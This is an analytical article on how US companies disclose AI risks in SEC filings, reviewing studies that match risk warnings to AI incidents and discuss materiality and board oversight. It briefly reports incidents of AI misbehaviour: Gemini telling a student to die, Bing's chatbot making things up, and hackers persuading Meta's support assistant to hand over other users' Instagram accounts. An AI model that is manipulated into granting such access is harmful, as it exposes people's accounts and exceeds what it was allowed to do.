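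*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) studied companies whose AI had been involved in harmful incidents and found that their warnings about many kinds of AI risk rose together after 2022. If companies had simply copied the pioneers, each warning should have spread gradually after the first company used it. But Microsoft warned about five kinds of AI risk, including biased data and threats to privacy, in August 2018, and at the end of 2022 no more than 5% of the companies disclosed any one of them. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a new kind of AI risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, and 27% came in the first quarter of 2024. Only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at the same company.

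This is good evidence that ChatGPT's release prompted the warnings and that companies' own accidents mostly did not. But it doesn't rule out copying, because the result would look much the same if law firms had sent similar drafts to hundreds of clients that winter.

### What the safe harbor rewards

The safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as a forecast that AI will cut costs, gives companies another reason to disclose risks, but boilerplate warnings don't qualify. The Pomerantz Monitor adds that even a specific warning may not protect a company if it doesn't match the risks the company faces. Pomerantz represents investors, so it has an interest in a strict reading of the safe harbor.

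By this standard, the 11 companies that cited reputational risk from AI without giving a cause may have gained little protection. Visa's statement that its AI is "subject to various risks at each stage of use" would also do little by itself, although the filing also mentions regulators and competitors. Tempus AI, a health care company, names inaccuracy, bias, toxic output and doubts about where data came from, which is closer to what the safe harbor calls for.

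Warnings can also become outdated. The Pomerantz Monitor argues that a company that repeats the same wording every year may be warning of something that has already happened. In 2019, Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle a charge that it had presented the misuse of user data as a hypothetical risk when it had already occurred. Not mentioning a risk at all is legally safer in some ways. As Allmendinger and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main antifraud rule, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements.

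For AI, most of this remains untested. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), the SEC has brought 23 AI-related actions in federal court since 2000. Only three involved public companies, all small, and most of the 23 concerned outright schemes, such as stock offerings that never took place.

### How generic are the warnings?

The Maastricht researchers searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies for a published list of AI terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Most of the 2024 reports were filed in early 2025. For that filing season, The Conference Board first reported that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks, and later reported 83%. Large companies therefore seem to warn about AI much more often than small ones, even though the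 Maastricht researchers counted any mention of AI in the risk factors, which is an easier test to meet than The Conference Board's.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 444 sentences from about 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology firms, to see what the warnings said. They found broad boilerplate in every group. The technology firms often attributed possible harms to other people's misuse or faulty data, and rarely to their own role in building the systems. Some companies were more specific. Cognizant, an IT services company, for example, said that testing new AI for accuracy and bias is costly and could reduce its profits.

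The researchers did not measure how common boilerplate is, so their conclusion that many disclosures are generic rests on a close reading of a small sample. But they were open about their method, and reported that the two readers agreed between 82% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the category.

They also complain that industry reports on the subject generally lack rigor and transparency, for example because they don't list their search terms. Their paper predates The Conference Board's study and names earlier reports by Arize AI and several law firms. The Conference Board's public documents don't list search terms either.

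### Matching warnings to incidents

A generic warning could still be accurate. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the rise from 12% to 72% as background. They asked whether companies had warned about the kinds of harm their AI later caused.

The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and identified who had provided or deployed the AI system in each. They then gathered 18,229 filings from the 328 companies among them that report to the SEC. A language model assigned each incident one of the 24 risk types in the MIT AI Risk Repository and used the same types to label passages about AI in the filings. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The researchers then checked whether each company had disclosed the incident's risk type before the incident, and whether it did so in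 its next filing.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings, so the incident counts as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet disclosed no matching risk before or after that incident.

The researchers had company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. The company disclosed the risk type in both filings in 845 cases, only in the later filing in 99, and only in the earlier one in 7. In the other 950 cases, or half, it disclosed the risk type in neither. That share varied greatly by kind of harm and by year.

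| Kind of harm | Incidents | Not disclosed before or after | Earlier period | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 33% | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society | 203 | 60% | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 169 | 98% | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |

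Companies disclosed the risk type in 67% of system failures, which are cases where AI makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so in only 2% of cases of social system harm, which includes damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and the concentration of power.

The standard for a match is lenient. In 89 of 94 covered incidents that the researchers checked, the filing described the kind of harm that occurred. But by one coder's count, 43 of those 89 matches relied on a general sentence. For instance, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as advance warning of Bing's chatbot making things up. Under a stricter test, more than half of the incidents would have counted as undisclosed.

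The gap between the 2% disclosure rate for social system harms and the 67% rate for system failures depends a lot on how finely the risks are divided. When the researchers grouped the 24 risk types into seven broader domains, the rate for social system harms rose to 42%, while the rate for system failures stayed at 67%. They prefer the finer categories, with good reason, because a broad one would treat a warning about inaccurate chatbots as a warning about harm to the news media. Social system harms were also the less disclosed of the two at every level of grouping.

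The results are also weak evidence about a typical S&P 500 company. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, partly because the databases depend on news coverage. Three quarters of the original 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC, and OpenAI had more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet. Among filers, the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents had warned in advance of 54% of theirs, compared with 17% for the other 137.

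The fall in undisclosed incidents to 26% in early 2026 suggests that the surge in disclosure The Conference Board measured partly reflected real risks. But a company that lists more risks will have warned about more of its incidents even if it has become no better at predicting them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on cybersecurity, which linked companies' risk disclosures to later breaches. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Now that 83% of the S&P 500 discloses an AI risk, the mere presence of a warning probably does little to help an investor predict which company will have the next incident.

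Companies rarely changed their warnings much after an incident. In 45% of the 845 covered cases, the text stayed the same, and in another 44% it changed without adding anything about the relevant risk. For example, Meta's January 2026 filing warned about security weaknesses in its AI tools. In April, hackers persuaded its AI support assistant to give them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's next filing revised the passage but did not acknowledge that the risk had materialized.

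### Whose harm is material?

Researchers call the investor-based standard in US filings financial materiality. Its defenders argue that harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Impact materiality requires a company to disclose harm to outsiders even if it never costs the company anything. Double materiality requires both kinds of disclosure. The EU has adopted it for sustainability reporting, but none of the ten topics in its standards specifically covers AI.

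Allmendinger and colleagues argue that their results fit financial materiality. People can complain, sue or leave when a company violates their privacy, but no particular person has a claim against a company for weakening the press. Even where companies did disclose a risk, they often described only the danger to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the repository's AI safety and failures category, the relevant passages named no one else as harmed.

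Companies had not disclosed the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents, even though scams should be bad for the platforms that carry them. The researchers attribute this to the losses falling on the victims, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Company size also matters. Amazon had warned in advance of 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple of 12 of its 72, perhaps because no single incident would affect the finances of companies that large.

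The study acknowledges that it can't show that any company broke the rules. It had data on what companies disclosed but not on what the incidents cost them, so an undisclosed harm may have been immaterial to investors, or the company may have failed to report something it should have. If most of these harms cost the companies little, the filings are working as the SEC intends.

The authors want either impact materiality or public authorities that make such harms expensive, for instance through fines. The second option would work within the existing rules, because a large enough fine is material to any investor. But it depends on regulators being willing to punish harms spread across a whole society, which are the hardest to trace to one company.

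### Does disclosure come with risk management?

The Conference Board's April 2026 figures suggest boards have added AI expertise much more slowly than companies have added AI warnings. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. At about 11 directors per board, 2.7% is roughly 150 people, so at most three in ten boards could have even one. Over the same period, cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27%, and technology expertise from 20% to 51%.

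In the accompanying survey of 130 executives, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI, 51% called it moderately fluent, and 25% said it had little or no fluency. Only 9% said their company was very prepared to comply with AI regulation.

Nikitas found in *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar* that about 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in their proxy statements. A 2025 PwC survey of directors found that 35% of boards had formally made AI part of their oversight. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that some boards oversee AI without disclosing it.

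A board can also supervise AI without an AI specialist, just as it can supervise a factory without an engineer. Managers do most of the work, and the evidence on them is more encouraging. *AI governance from principles to practices* (Society for Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that 70% of companies align their AI governance with the risk management framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. But the framework is voluntary, and a company can claim to follow it without changing much.

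*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked for more direct evidence in the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies, including annual reports, AI policies and ethics principles. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks in the MIT repository. This is compatible with The Conference Board's 83%, because its sample is worldwide and the MIT repository leaves out some business risks, such as losing customers to a competitor with better AI.

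The researchers found that 71 of the 100 companies reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk. Since only 68 acknowledged a risk, at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any risk. Companies rarely linked a measure to a particular risk, so an outsider can't tell whether the measure is adequate. Saeri and colleagues call disclosure an imperfect proxy. A company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one and do nothing about it.

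They also compared the companies' statements with the judgments of 272 AI risk experts and found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, which experts rated among the most severe risks. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only 2 acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. Companies were more likely to acknowledge risks to which experts thought their own sector was vulnerable, which again fits the idea that they disclose what could hurt them. However, the experts were forecasting harm up to 2030, so their ranking is not a record of harm either.

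Disclosure has changed corporate behavior in other fields. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. When the UK required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. Both rules made companies publish records of past events that outsiders could compare from year to year, whereas AI risk factors mostly describe what might happen. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, the companies themselves reported 33.
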